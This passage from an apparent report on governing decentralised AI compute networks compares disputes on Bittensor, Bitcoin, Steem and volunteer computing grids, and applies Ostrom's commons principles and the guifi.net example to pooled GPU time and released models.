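Ethereum has many thousands of validators, but most of them don't choose the transactions in the blocks they propose. Specialist companies called builders assemble the blocks and pay validators to use them. Relays pass the blocks from builders to validators. After the sanctions on Tornado Cash, a few relays refused to pass on blocks that contained its transactions. Validators who used only those relays therefore proposed blocks without Tornado Cash transactions, whatever they thought of the sanctions.

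This delayed the transactions but couldn't keep them out. If three-quarters of blocks exclude them, each new block has a one-in-four chance of including a waiting transaction, so the transaction waits four blocks on average. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, which makes the average wait about 48 seconds. To exclude the transactions completely, validators would also have had to reject other people's blocks that contained them.

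The share of blocks affected later fell, and the US lifted the sanctions. But the relays served as a control point while the exclusion lasted, and the usual measures of stake would not have revealed this because a relay needs no stake. A relay's influence depends on how many validators find it convenient and profitable to use, and they can switch to another relay much more easily than a GPU owner can find another chip supplier.

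### Are there working alternatives?

Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen are more optimistic in *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, which the Decentralization Research Center published in October 2026. They accept that chip manufacturing and the training of the largest models remain concentrated, but conclude that "everywhere else, working systems exist" and that these systems can be useful without matching the most advanced models. They base this on 36 interviews, nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards, and three case studies.

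The centre favours the decentralisation it studies. One of its earlier reports presents decentralised AI as a route to a more equitable, safe and transparent future. The people interviewed were building or studying the alternatives, and the organisations behind three of these alternatives, including the Ethereum Foundation, wrote the case studies themselves. These sources are useful for finding out what exists, but they are poor evidence of how often such projects fail or how many people use them.

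Their main finding is still believable, because one working system at each layer is enough to show that an alternative is possible. Covenant-72B would count as one for training a medium-sized model. But its contributors used Nvidia chips and Cloudflare's storage, so they still depended on the companies at other layers.

Dependence also matters less where people can change supplier quickly. Covenant AI could probably have moved its files to another storage company within days if it had kept copies, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. Vance-Law and Bligen's alternatives are therefore most valuable where users can switch to them before a supplier's refusal does lasting damage. They agree that chip supply remains concentrated, and a pooled network's best protection there may be to accept many kinds of hardware, including older and cheaper cards, so that no single manufacturer can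 stop it from growing.

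## Case reports: disputes that showed who was in charge

Suppliers and governments put pressure on a network from outside. Inside the network, it is often unclear who is in charge until a dispute forces members to use whatever power they have. Disputes that reach the press are unusual, and the people who describe them have often taken sides, so a single case can show that something is possible but not how often it happens.

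### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

The contributors who trained Covenant-72B supplied the GPUs, so neither Covenant AI nor Bittensor's founders owned the machines. Covenant AI owned three subnets. Templar trained new models, Basilica handled compute, and Grail refined models after their first training. A subnet's owner holds a digital key that receives 18% of the tokens the subnet pays out.

On 9 April 2026, about a month after Covenant described Covenant-72B, the company's founder, Sam Dare, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. He blamed Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare accused Steeves of cutting off new tokens ("emissions") to Covenant's subnets, taking away the company's power to moderate its own discussion channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete, and selling tokens to pressure it. He also said that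 Steeves controlled the three-person group that approves Bittensor's upgrades.

Steeves answered most of this the next day, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports.

| Dare's charge | Steeves's answer | Where the evidence stands |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions | He can't suspend them. He sold subnet tokens, which changed emissions as any sale does | Steeves admits the sales. Nobody has shown that he used a special power |
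| He removed moderation rights | He stopped Dare from deleting critical posts for a while, and Dare remained a moderator | Both agree that Steeves restricted Dare. They disagree about how far and why |
| He declared Covenant's infrastructure obsolete | He was not sure what this meant | Unresolved |
| He used token sales as a threat | He sold less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams | Steeves admits selling. His motive is disputed |
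| He controls the upgrade group | No direct answer | Alleged, with some circumstantial support |

The first charge and its answer may describe the same event, since a subnet's emissions at the time followed the net flow of money into it. *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) explains that the network averaged these flows over about 87 days and that a subnet could receive no emissions. If one of Covenant's subnets was already close to receiving none, an ordinary sale by a large holder might have cut its emissions to zero. In that case, Steeves could have cost Dare his income and still have had no privilege "beyond what normal TAO holders have", as he said.

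Steeves said he sold because Covenant's subnets were not running and were destroying nearly all of their miners' rewards instead of paying them out. That may have been a good reason to sell, but destroying rewards didn't set Covenant's subnets apart from most others on Bittensor. Gaspar cites data from the following week in which 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of their miners' rewards.

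The charge about upgrades matters most for the network as a whole, but it has the least complete evidence. On the day of Dare's announcement, a new website called Tao Papers published what it said were leaked documents and an analysis of the blockchain. Unchained's *Covenant AI Calls Bittensor Decentralization Theatre, Exits Network as TAO Falls 15%* reports that the site claimed 38 of 41 upgrades since 2023 had come from infrastructure controlled by Steeves. The other two key holders supposedly signed within minutes, without public discussion. Unchained doesn't say whether anyone checked these claims.

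Blockworks offers some indirect support. Any two of the three key holders can approve an upgrade, and all three are employees of the Opentensor Foundation, which Steeves ran until February 2026. If they worked there while he ran it, he was their boss until two months before the dispute. That would have given him influence over them even if he didn't hold all the keys himself, but it doesn't show that they followed his instructions. The foundation has not disclosed their names, so outsiders cannot easily ask them.

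### Covenant's own sale

Dare's conduct is easier to trace than Steeves's. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* found two transfers on the blockchain, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO, within hours of the announcement. Covenant had sold its subnet tokens for about $10 million. Gaspar reports that the prices of the three subnets' tokens fell by as much as 40% almost immediately. TAO dropped from about $338 to $285 in two hours and later to $262.

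Contributors and investors who still held these tokens lost money, and many accused Dare of a "rug pull", in which a project's founders sell their holdings and abandon it. Another subnet's owner, known as Fish, also portrayed Dare as ungrateful. He said that Steeves had built the first versions of Templar and Grail, given Dare the owner key to Templar for free and found developers to help him. Fish said Steeves had sold about 5% of his tokens, while Steeves said he had sold less than 1% of what he had invested. Both could be right, because the percentages have different bases.

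We can't tell from the sale whether Dare's accusations were sincere. Dare might have invented a grievance to cash in, but believing that one man controlled the network would also have been a reason to sell. Gaspar, who owns a Bittensor data business that benefits from interest in the network, writes that Steeves "dispelled" many of the allegations. That is too generous, because Steeves mostly answered with denials. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* was more careful, noting at the time that there was no independent confirmation of Dare's charges.

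The contributors apparently carried on without Covenant AI. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that miners restarted all three subnets from open-source code. The report comes from a vendor's blog and needs confirmation, but it fits what is known about the software. If it is right, the technical side of a subnet was easy to restore.

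The people who did the work could run the machines themselves, but Bittensor gave them no way to remove Covenant, the owner that had left. Later in April, Steeves, known online as Const, told a community call that Covenant's key was still receiving its 18%, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade. Here Are His Answers*.

### Ownership by locked stake

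Steeves's remedy was to let token holders replace a subnet's owner. Anyone can lock a subnet's tokens behind a particular key, and the longer the tokens stay there, the more they count. Bittensor calls this weight "conviction". Steeves planned to use it first on Covenant's three subnets and then on other mature ones. Bittensor had intended to let token holders elect subnet managers a year earlier, but put this off to give owners more control at the start.

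Locking first went live as an optional signal of commitment, in TAO Daily's *Conviction is live. Here's how to track which subnets are locking up*, with no takeovers possible. The July 2026 upgrade gave it force. Arbos (2026), in *The V431 Upgrade*, sets out the rule: once a subnet was more than a year old and the total conviction on it exceeded 10% of its tokens, ownership went to the key with the most. If someone makes a permanent lock of L tokens, its conviction after t days is roughly:

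C = L × (1 − e^(−t/43))

About 63% of the locked tokens therefore count after 43 days, and 86% after 86 days. An owner's tokens count in full straight away.

The threshold for taking over a subnet soon rose. Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) explains that, from August, a challenger's own key must have conviction above 18% of the eligible tokens, which exclude those the network holds or has destroyed. Suppose a subnet has one million eligible tokens and a challenger permanently locks 200,000. The challenger's conviction reaches 126,000 after 43 days and passes the required 180,000 after about 99. But all of this is public, and an owner who locks 200,001 tokens as late as day 98 keeps the subnet.

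Bittensor estimated the cost of taking over each of the 88 subnets that were old enough to be taken over. The August change raised the median cost from 1,765 TAO to 3,915 and cut the number of subnets that would cost less than 1,000 TAO from 23 to 5. This partly addressed one subnet owner's worry, reported in TAO Daily's *Bittensor Subnet Owners on Conviction*, that seizing a low-value subnet might be cheaper than buying a new place on the network. It also made incumbents safer. In August the owner's key led on all 88 subnets. It remains unclear whether the community took Covenant's subnets back.

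On the April call, Steeves made a reasonable case for the rule. Someone who seizes a subnet has to lock up a lot of tokens, so if everyone else sells in protest, the new owner takes the loss and can't sell. Validators can also refuse to cooperate with the new owner. Under the old system, an owner could leave and keep collecting income indefinitely.

But the rule does little for people who supply the machines. Someone who ran eight GPUs throughout the training of Covenant-72B and sold every reward to pay for electricity has no conviction, while an investor who never ran a GPU can have plenty. Steeves said he was a top holder of Templar's tokens and would lock all of his, then hand the subnet to a team that emerged from its miners. The miners would be relying on him to keep that promise.

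The change also went through the upgrade group that Dare had accused Steeves of controlling. Rao Foundation's *RaoFoundation/subtensor v431*, the release notice for the July upgrade, included a request for the group's three members to sign so that the upgrade could take effect. A formula now limits the power of subnet owners, but the people who approve upgrades were able to put it in place and then tighten it within about a month.

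Dare was probably right that a subnet's owner could depend heavily on Steeves, though the more serious charge of secret control is unproven. Contributors also depended heavily on Dare. They had no vote when his company sold its tokens, and most learned of its departure from a public post.

### SegWit2x: why most of the mining power was not enough

In May 2017, 58 Bitcoin companies tried to settle a long argument about the network's capacity by signing an agreement in New York. Each block of payments could hold about one megabyte, and fees were rising as blocks filled up. The companies agreed to adopt SegWit, a more efficient way of storing payments, and then to double the basic block size to two megabytes. Bitcoin's miners own their machines, but pool operators spoke for most of them, and the signatories claimed to represent more than 83% of Bitcoin's mining power.

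The companies got the first half when SegWit came into force that August, but they weren't solely responsible, because a rival campaign of users had threatened to reject blocks from miners who didn't support SegWit. The second half, known as SegWit2x, would have taken effect in November.

A majority of miners can decide which valid payments enter Bitcoin's record, but they can't make anybody else accept an invalid block. Exchanges, shops and private users run their own nodes, which are programs that check every block. Existing nodes would have rejected the new two-megabyte blocks, however much computing power miners used to produce them. Miners who produced such blocks would have earned coins that only people with the new software recognised.

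Most nodes ran Bitcoin Core, whose main developers strongly opposed the change. Exchanges disagreed on which version they would call Bitcoin if the network split. Bitfinex said the existing version would keep the name, while Coinbase planned to give it to the version with the most mining work behind it. Traders already betting on the outcome valued the proposed coin at a fraction of the existing one, so miners who switched risked spending the same amount on electricity to earn much less.

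On 8 November, about a week before the planned change, six leaders of the project called it off. They wrote that they had not built enough agreement and feared splitting the community.

This dispute is good evidence that owning or directing most of the machines doesn't always give control, but weaker evidence that ordinary users were in charge. The developers of the most popular software had an advantage because people who did nothing stayed with their version, and exchanges could influence which coin had a market. Users mattered mainly because others expected them to resist as a group.

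Bitcoin nodes can reject a miner's block without permission from any scorer. GPU owners in a run like Covenant-72B have less protection of this kind, because their income depends on a validator's scores.

### Steem and Hive: votes from customers' deposits

Steem was a social media blockchain where writers earned tokens when readers liked their posts. Token holders elected twenty operators, called witnesses, who ran most of the machines that added blocks to its record. Each holder could give the full weight of their tokens to each of up to 30 candidates.

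That last detail allowed a bare majority of the votes cast to fill every seat. If one group has 51 votes and another has 49, the larger group can give all 51 to each of its twenty favourites, while the other group's candidates get only 49 each.

Steemit Inc, the company behind the main website, held roughly a fifth of the tokens. It had acquired most of them early and told users it would spend them on development and not vote with them. In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain called Tron, bought the company. The witnesses feared he would use those tokens to take over, so they installed an update that froze the tokens.

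Sun's side also got votes from the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, where customers had left millions of tokens. On 2 March the three exchanges locked up many of these tokens, which gave the exchanges voting rights, and voted for a new set of witnesses. The new witnesses took all twenty seats and lifted the freeze.

The depositors had not chosen to have their tokens used this way. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said the exchange had thought it was approving a routine upgrade. Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes after a public outcry, but the tokens they had locked took 13 weeks to release in full. Other holders organised and won back some of the witness seats, but neither side had the 17 it needed to change the rules.

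On 20 March, many of the original witnesses and developers started Hive, a copy of the network. They copied users' posts and balances but left out the tokens held by Steemit Inc and by some accounts that had supported Sun's witnesses. Major exchanges listed the new coin, and Hive survived. In May, the witnesses still running Steem approved an update that took about 23.6 million tokens, then worth around $5 million, from 64 accounts, including those of prominent Hive supporters.

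Hive is strong evidence that forking is a real threat. Its supporters could take nearly everything that mattered because the software was open, the posts were on a public record, and many of the people who ran the network left together. The community also had its own coin to pay them. Contributors to Pluralis's sliced model could not have left this way.

The fork didn't restore neutral rules, because both sides used control of the software to take away or exclude their opponents' tokens. The original witnesses could defend this by saying that Steemit Inc had promised not to vote with its share. Users who disliked both groups of witnesses could choose between the two networks but had few votes in either.

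### A minority Bitcoin fork in 2026

In August 2026 a much smaller group tried to change Bitcoin's rules without majority support. Their proposal, BIP-110, would have limited the data, such as images, that people could attach to payments. The main advocate was Luke Dashjr, who maintains Bitcoin Knots, an alternative to Bitcoin Core. He was also chairman and chief technology officer of Ocean, a mining pool, until he announced a sabbatical from the company that month.

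Any miner or node owner was free to adopt the proposal. The financial news site CVJ.CH reports that only 51 blocks signalled support, all from Ocean. At its peak the proposal had the support of 2.53% of Bitcoin's mining power, while normal activation required 55%. On 8 August nodes that enforced the rule began rejecting blocks that didn't signal for it, which split them from the rest of the network. They received two new blocks before production stopped on their side of the split.

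Such a small fork would have found it hard to survive because Bitcoin adjusts its mining difficulty only every 2,016 blocks. Even if the fork had kept all 2.53% of the mining power, it would have found a block about every 6.6 hours instead of every ten minutes, and the difficulty would have taken around 18 months to adjust. Supporters have discussed changing the mining method so that they would no longer need the existing miners, but have not decided to do it.

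Dashjr was also one of six editors who number and file proposals to change Bitcoin, a role that did not depend on computing power. The editors don't decide which rules the network adopts, so their reputation depends on treating proposals evenly. On 9 August a fellow editor, Mark Erhardt, asked for his removal on the grounds that he had used the job to help a proposal he was promoting. Erhardt said that Dashjr had tried to assign the proposal a number publicly before the usual discussion, and had approved a change to the proposal files minutes after it appeared. He also pointed out that Dashjr had done very little editing since 2024.

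Dashjr objected to Erhardt's request within an hour and called it an abuse of power. There was no written rule for removing an editor, so supporters gave the request 31 thumbs-up reactions on GitHub, where the files are kept. The other editors removed Dashjr's access within 26 hours of the request, without a hearing.

The removal is a mild version of the problem Freeman described. A few insiders filled a gap in the rules as they went along, and Dashjr had nobody to appeal to. But they gave their reasons in public, and he lost only a clerical post. He can still write and distribute software, and he still maintains Bitcoin Knots. BIP-110's defeat was a separate matter, since those who controlled almost all of the mining power had ignored it before anyone asked for his removal.

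### SETI@home and World Community Grid

SETI@home's volunteers owned the computers, and the University of California, Berkeley, ran the servers. In early March 2020, after more than twenty years, the Berkeley team announced that it would stop sending work at the end of the month. It said it had analysed all the data it needed for the time being, and running the network took time away from studying the results.

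This was hardly a dispute, because the team's reasons were sensible and the volunteers had lost no investment comparable to Covenant's tokens. Still, the volunteers had no vote on the closure, and their machines had nothing to do once Berkeley's servers stopped assigning work. They could only complain on the message boards, stop donating money or switch their computers to another project.

The volunteers couldn't easily have continued SETI@home without Berkeley. The software was open, but they would also have needed a supply of telescope data, servers to divide it up and scientists willing to examine the results.

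IBM launched World Community Grid in 2004 to apply volunteers' computing power to medical and environmental research. Volunteers gave it more than two million years of computing time. In September 2021, IBM announced that it had transferred the grid to the Krembil Research Institute, part of a hospital network in Toronto. Krembil was a natural fit because its scientists already used the grid for cancer research, but the volunteers did not choose it, and IBM did not need their approval.

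Volunteers on the grid could opt out of particular research projects, and the results went into the public domain. They were less able to run a rival grid, because some of the scientific applications were not open source, although the program on their computers was. Moving the servers to Krembil interrupted the work for months in 2022, and volunteers could do little except wait or help another project.

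Volunteers might have persuaded either organisation to fix a badly run project by threatening to leave, because the organisation would still have needed their machines. That threat could not prevent SETI@home's closure, since Berkeley had already decided to manage without them. Leaving could have made the grid less valuable to Krembil, but only if thousands of volunteers who mostly knew one another through message boards had left together.

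## Field studies: irrigation, fisheries and community networks

People who know one another only through a message board find it hard to act together, but some groups of farmers and fishers who share a resource have done so for centuries. Many scholars once assumed that people who share a pasture or a fishing ground will ruin it, because each gains by taking more and everyone bears the loss. Some therefore wanted the state to take charge, and others wanted to divide the resource into private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, asked how some communities had succeeded without either.

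A commons is a resource that its users share and govern by rules they help to make. Using other researchers' fieldwork, Ostrom compared mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan with irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest of these systems had lasted more than 100 years and the oldest more than 1,000. Their detailed rules differed too much to explain why they had all survived, so she looked for more general features they shared and found eight, which she called design principles.

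### Eight principles and where they came from

1. Clear boundaries. Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it. In 1483 the Swiss village of Törbel formed an association to manage its alpine pastures. A stranger who bought land in the village gained no right to graze cows on them, and the existing members decided whom to admit.

2. Rules that suit the place, with benefits in proportion to contributions. In the northern Philippines, nine irrigation societies share a brush dam, which the river destroys every year, sometimes more than once. The three societies that supplied 48% of the labour and materials received 55% of the water, and the three that supplied 22% received 20%.

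3. A say for most users in changing the rules. In 1435, 84 farmers who shared two canals in Valencia, Spain, met at a monastery to agree who could take water, who would maintain the canals and what rule-breakers would pay. Valencia's farmers were still electing their canal officials when Ostrom wrote.

4. Monitors who are users or answer to them. Each Valencian canal has guards, and the elected official in charge of them must farm land on that canal. Farmers also watch one another, since the next in line for water is usually waiting by his own gate.

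5. Penalties that start small. Japanese villages sent guards to patrol the common forests, and an occasional offender might only have to give the guard some cash and sake. Serious offenders could face banishment. One guard caught thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles for their vegetables before the permitted date. They believed the headman had set the date too late, and the village let them off with a donation to its school.

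6. A quick and cheap way to settle disputes. Valencia's water court meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. Canal officials question the farmers, without lawyers, and decide on the spot. An official whose own canal is involved doesn't take part in the decision.

7. A government that lets users organise. A Philippine law of 1976 allowed only individuals and legal entities to hold water rights, so the nine societies registered their federation as a company. Inshore fishers are often less secure. If officials believe that only the state can make rules, anyone who dislikes a local fishing rule can ask them to overturn it.

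8. Several layers of organisation for larger systems. Each of the nine Philippine societies manages its own money and canals, and divides its members into work teams of five to ten. The federation's board decides when to rebuild the dam that they all need.

Ostrom argued that these principles work together. Most people will follow a burdensome rule if they believe that others are following it, and monitoring gives them a reason to believe it. In the fifteenth century, about 1,000 farmers in the Spanish district of Castellón each had roughly 25 opportunities a year to steal water. Guards recorded about 200 thefts a year, or 0.8% of the opportunities. Even if the guards missed three of every four thefts, farmers passed up about 97% of their opportunities to steal. The fines were a few pennies at most, though stolen water could save a crop. About a third of the farmers had a brush with a guard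 in a typical year, which reminded everyone that the guards were watching.

These communities weren't always democratic. In Alicante, farther down the Spanish coast, a farmer needed 1.8 hectares of land to vote in the irrigation assembly, and 63% of the farms had less than one hectare. But a farmer with 50 hectares had no more votes than one with two, whereas Bittensor gives more weight to larger stakes. Alicante's farmers also traded water using paper scrip, for as little as 20 seconds of flow, and buying scrip didn't give them more votes. A compute network could likewise let its members trade GPU time without changing who controls the network.

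### Did the principles hold up elsewhere?

Ostrom chose her main cases because they had lasted. This makes it hard to tell whether the principles kept them going, since communities that failed might have had the same rules. She examined some failures later in the book, but she called her list "still quite speculative".

Twenty years later, *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) collected 91 studies published after Ostrom's book. Two people separately scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive), and the lower score was used when they disagreed. The average was 3.73, but the nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33. Much of the criticism therefore came from argument rather than fieldwork.

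The more detailed studies covered 77 separate cases. For each case, Cox and colleagues recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully and which principles it followed, leaving a blank where the evidence was unclear. They also split three of the principles in two. The percentages below come from their counts.

| Principle | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it | Cases with enough evidence |
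|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around users | 94% | 27% | 63 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 85% | 56% | 42 |
| Rules suited to local conditions | 100% | 50% | 30 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 92% | 10% | 22 |
| Users help to change the rules | 77% | 30% | 49 |
| Monitors are present | 91% | 36% | 63 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 93% | 11% | 38 |
| Graduated penalties | 76% | 37% | 36 |
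| Cheap settlement of disputes | 93% | 57% | 42 |
| Government recognises the right to organise | 90% | 65% | 51 |
| Several layers of organisation | 87% | 65% | 51 |

Successful communities differed most from failed ones in having accountable monitors and proportional benefits. More than a third of the failed communities had monitors, but only one in nine had monitors who answered to the users. This is a warning for projects like Covenant-72B, which had no published way for contributors to replace the validator that checked their work. Government recognition and layered organisation were common among the failed communities too, so a community may need them, but they clearly aren't enough.

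The evidence is limited because the result for accountable monitors includes only nine failures and the result for proportional benefits only ten. Cox and colleagues also relied on the original researchers' judgements, and researchers who already believed in Ostrom's principles might have found them wherever a community was doing well. Studies that set out to test the principles were slightly less favourable than those that never mentioned them (3.60 against 3.97), which is some evidence against this bias, although the difference could be due to chance.

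These correlations also don't prove that the principles caused success. Cox and colleagues cite a study by Agrawal and Chhatre of 95 community forests in India, where forests with guards were in worse condition than those without. Villagers tended to hire guards when a forest was already in poor condition, so the guards probably didn't cause the damage. Causation could run the other way for other principles too. For example, a prosperous community can more easily afford meetings and courts.

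Some critics think the principles are too rigid. Herders in the Sahel share overlapping zones and negotiate access as they need it, so a fixed boundary could do harm. In a Zimbabwean district, villagers preferred to spend time reaching agreement about water rather than impose penalties. Other critics say the principles leave out trust, or the influence of outside markets. In Papua New Guinea, fishing communities close to markets had probably taken too many of the most valuable fish.

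Cox and colleagues accepted that the list was incomplete. They kept all eight principles but split the first two, and added that rules should suit local social conditions as well as the environment. They also separated monitoring the users from monitoring the resource, because a community can catch every rule-breaker and still not notice that the fish are disappearing. They recommended treating the principles as features that make success more likely, not as a recipe, and were unsure whether the principles would work for much larger systems.

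### What kind of good is compute?

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether anyone can keep other people out. Fish in the sea are a common-pool resource, because each catch leaves fewer fish and it is hard to exclude other boats. Using an hour of GPU time also leaves less for others, but the owner can easily turn other users away, so GPU time is a private good, like a night in a hotel room. A pool of GPUs becomes a commons only if the owners agree to share it.

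A released model is a public good because anyone can copy it without leaving less for others, and nobody can take the copies back. When a company keeps a model on its own servers, the weights don't wear out with use either, but the company can refuse customers. Running either kind of model takes GPU time, even if the model itself is free.

Unlike a fishery, pooled compute loses more from idleness than from overuse. Overfishing this year leaves fewer fish to breed next year, but a GPU that works all night can do about as much the next day. Alicante could save water behind a dam, but nobody can save unused GPU hours. They are more like water in Valencia, where a farmer who hadn't opened his gate when the water arrived had to wait for the next rotation. A compute network should therefore be careful about reserving hours for members who may not use them.

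Most of Ostrom's principles carry over to GPU time. The network has to establish whose machines belong to it, divide the hours when too many people want them, and reward owners in proportion to the useful work their machines do. It can record each member's use automatically, which is easier than counting cows on a mountain pasture. Checking that a machine did the work its owner claims is harder. As Cox and colleagues' distinction suggests, the network needs to monitor the machines' condition and spare capacity as well as the members' honesty.

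Fewer principles apply to a released model. Rationing it would be pointless, and the network couldn't punish misuse by taking back a copy. The principles matter mainly while the model is being made, when contributors can still argue about the training text, the costs and the terms of release. Keeping benefits proportional to contributions is especially difficult, because people who contributed nothing can use the model just as freely. Pluralis tries to solve this by keeping its sliced model inside the network, which lets an operator withhold it.

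### Strangers, movable machines and suppliers

The villagers Ostrom studied knew one another and expected their grandchildren to inherit the same fields. A small fine worked partly because everyone would hear about it. Guards in Castellón could treat a first offence gently because they knew who had offended before. In a permissionless network, someone who loses a good reputation can return under a new name unless the network checks identities or requires a deposit that cheats would forfeit, and deposits favour people with money to spare.

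GPU owners can also move their machines to another network overnight, whereas irrigators can't move their fields. In 1980, members of the Philippine societies owed an average of about 39 days of unpaid work, some of it dangerous, and turned up for about 94% of it. They needed the dam, and GPU owners probably wouldn't do as much for a network they could leave that evening. Research that Cox and colleagues review suggests that communities manage a resource more reliably when they depend on it. Requiring owners to stay longer might make them more committed, but it would also make it harder for them to leave a bad operator.

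The third difference is that a compute network, unlike a pasture, needs a supplier, and only a few manufacturers make the chips. The closest parallel among Ostrom's cases is again Alicante, where farmers bought extra water from private companies and depended on one large dam. The Spanish crown took over the dam in 1739 and kept it for a century. After the farmers got it back, they waited another 25 years for the right to choose their own officials. Their good rules for sharing water hadn't protected them from a more powerful outsider. Ostrom's seventh principle covers governments, but none of the eight covers how users should deal with a dominant supplier.

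### guifi.net, a network that its users built

Guifi.net is a closer comparison, because its users had to build the resource before they could share it. It began in 2004 in Osona, a county in Catalonia where telephone companies had left many rural areas without broadband. Residents put up radio antennas to connect homes, farms and public buildings, and later added optical fibre. Baig, Roca and colleagues described how the network worked in *guifi.net, a crowdsourced network infrastructure held in common* (2015). Baig Viñas, a co-author of that article, expanded on the account in *Development and management of collective network and cloud computing infrastructures* (2019). He worked with guifi.net's foundation, which helped to fund his research.

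Guifi.net had more than 50,000 working nodes (connected locations) in January 2019, and Baig Viñas puts the number of people who benefited at over 100,000. In September 2019, more than 30 small and medium-sized companies sold services over the network. *Blockchain for Economically Sustainable Wireless Mesh Networks* (2018) gives a lower figure of more than 34,000 routers, perhaps because it counts equipment differently. All these figures are at least seven years old, so they show how large such a network can become but not guifi.net's current size.

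Individuals and companies own separate pieces of equipment, and a licence sets the terms for combining them into a common network. Anyone may use the network for any purpose, including business, on equal terms. Users must contribute to building and maintaining it according to their use. A company that lays a cable can earn money by serving customers over it, but can't shut out competitors or sell access on whatever terms it likes. Companies therefore compete on price and service rather than cable ownership. Baig Viñas compares the arrangement to free software, which is also shared work protected by a licence, but points out that software costs nothing to copy while cables are expensive.

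In 2008, the community set up a foundation, which develops the network's rules, oversees the project and runs its most critical services. This puts several control points in one organisation. But the foundation is publicly named, is on the Catalan government's register of foundations, and has a legal duty under its statutes to look after the network. People with a complaint therefore know whom to approach, though that doesn't give them the power to replace the foundation's board.

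The companies settle their costs through a compensation system. Each declares what it has spent on the shared network and how much it has used. The foundation checks these claims against its own traffic measurements, its inventory of equipment and an agreed list of standard costs. Suppose three companies share equipment that costs €10,000 a month:

| Company | Already paid | Share of traffic | Fair share of cost | Settlement |
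|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €7,000 | 50% | €5,000 | Receives €2,000 |
| B | €3,000 | 30% | €3,000 | Nothing due |
| C | €0 | 20% | €2,000 | Pays €2,000 |

This puts Ostrom's second principle into practice and lets a newcomer start selling services without first building a whole network. Guifi.net also has a formal dispute procedure with graduated penalties, according to *Community Networks and Sustainability* (2017), a survey that Baig Viñas co-wrote. Donors to the infrastructure can get certificates that reduce their taxes.

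In 2018 the foundation was still checking claims by hand, which becomes harder as a network grows. Some internet companies had used hidden nodes to avoid declaring their use of the network, so participants had to register their identity and equipment. Guifi.net is therefore open to everyone but not anonymous. Funding is a problem for community networks in general. *Making Community Networks Economically Sustainable* (Baig, Dalmau and colleagues, 2016) describes a continuing debate about how they can grow beyond what volunteers will do and donate. Guifi.net responded by letting companies make a profit, although Baig Viñas warns that a few participants interested only in profit could ruin everyone else's work.

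Guifi.net also depends on outside suppliers to connect its members to the rest of the internet. Members used to buy this connection at retail prices. By buying together on the wholesale market, they got a much better service for considerably less money. Members of a compute network could also buy chips or hosting jointly, which would improve their bargaining position, though they would still depend on suppliers.

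Baig Viñas concludes that guifi.net meets Ostrom's principles almost entirely and that a similar arrangement should work for cloud computing. An independent assessment would be more convincing, but the network's size suggests that the principles can work at a larger scale than a village. It is less certain that the arrangement would work for cloud computing. The owner of a cable between two farms has little reason to pull it out, because it is useful only where it lies, and each new link makes the network more useful to the neighbours. A GPU is just as useful to a competing network, so a compute network would have to give owners other reasons to stay.

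### Ostrom's principles for a compute network

The table applies her eight principles separately to pooled GPU time and to a model that the network plans to release.

| Principle | What pooled GPU time would need | What a released model would need |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A register of members and machines, with admission rules that no single operator can change | A record of who contributed, but no limit on who may use it |
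| Local fit and proportional benefits | Hours or income in proportion to useful work, with fair allowance for different hardware and connections | An agreement before training on who pays, since non-contributors will benefit too |
| A say in changing the rules | Votes for contributors on admission, tasks and pay, which nobody can simply buy | Votes on the purpose, the training text and the licence while contributors can still withhold their work |
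| Accountable monitoring | Checks on work, use and spare capacity by validators whom members can replace | Access to training records, so that members can see whether the organisers kept to the plan |
| Graduated penalties | A warning, then reduced pay, then suspension, with an identity check or deposit to discourage rejoining under a new name | Penalties for dishonest work during training, since nobody can recall a copy afterwards |
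| Cheap settlement of disputes | A named panel that can quickly restore pay or access, and whose members don't judge their own cases | The same panel during training, with a right to continue from the published weights |
| Recognition by government | A legal body that can sign contracts and deal with regulators for the members | Legal permission to publish the model |
| Several layers | Local groups that run their own machines, and a shared body for software and joint purchases | Separate groups for text, testing and later versions, with a shared body to approve each release |

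## Institutional comparisons: research grids, public supercomputers and cooperatives

Some institutions have pooled expensive computers in roughly this way for more than twenty years. The institutions that own the machines often have much more influence than the people who use them or the taxpayers who pay for them.

### The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, produces about 200 petabytes of data a year. CERN can't process all of it, so physicists use the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG), which started in 2002. WLCG's *Welcome to the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid* says the grid has around 160 computing centres in more than 40 countries. *Grid Computing for LHC*, from CIEMAT, a participating Spanish laboratory, lists 167 sites in 42 countries, with over a million processor cores, about 1.4 exabytes of disk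 and 2.9 exabytes of tape (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). *WLCG evolution towards the High-Luminosity LHC* (Litmaath, June 2026) puts the number of sites at more than 140, perhaps because some centres had merged or because the counts use different definitions.

Universities and national laboratories own most of the machines in the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid. CERN can supply only 20% to 30% of the storage and processing, and its partners supply the rest (WLCG, 2024). In 2024, fifteen large "Tier-1" centres shared the long-term storage with CERN, and more than 140 smaller ones, grouped into about 60 federations, did much of the analysis. The grid is still growing, and Serbia signed up in December 2025 to run a Tier-1 centre, according to CERN's *Worldwide LHC Computing Grid*.

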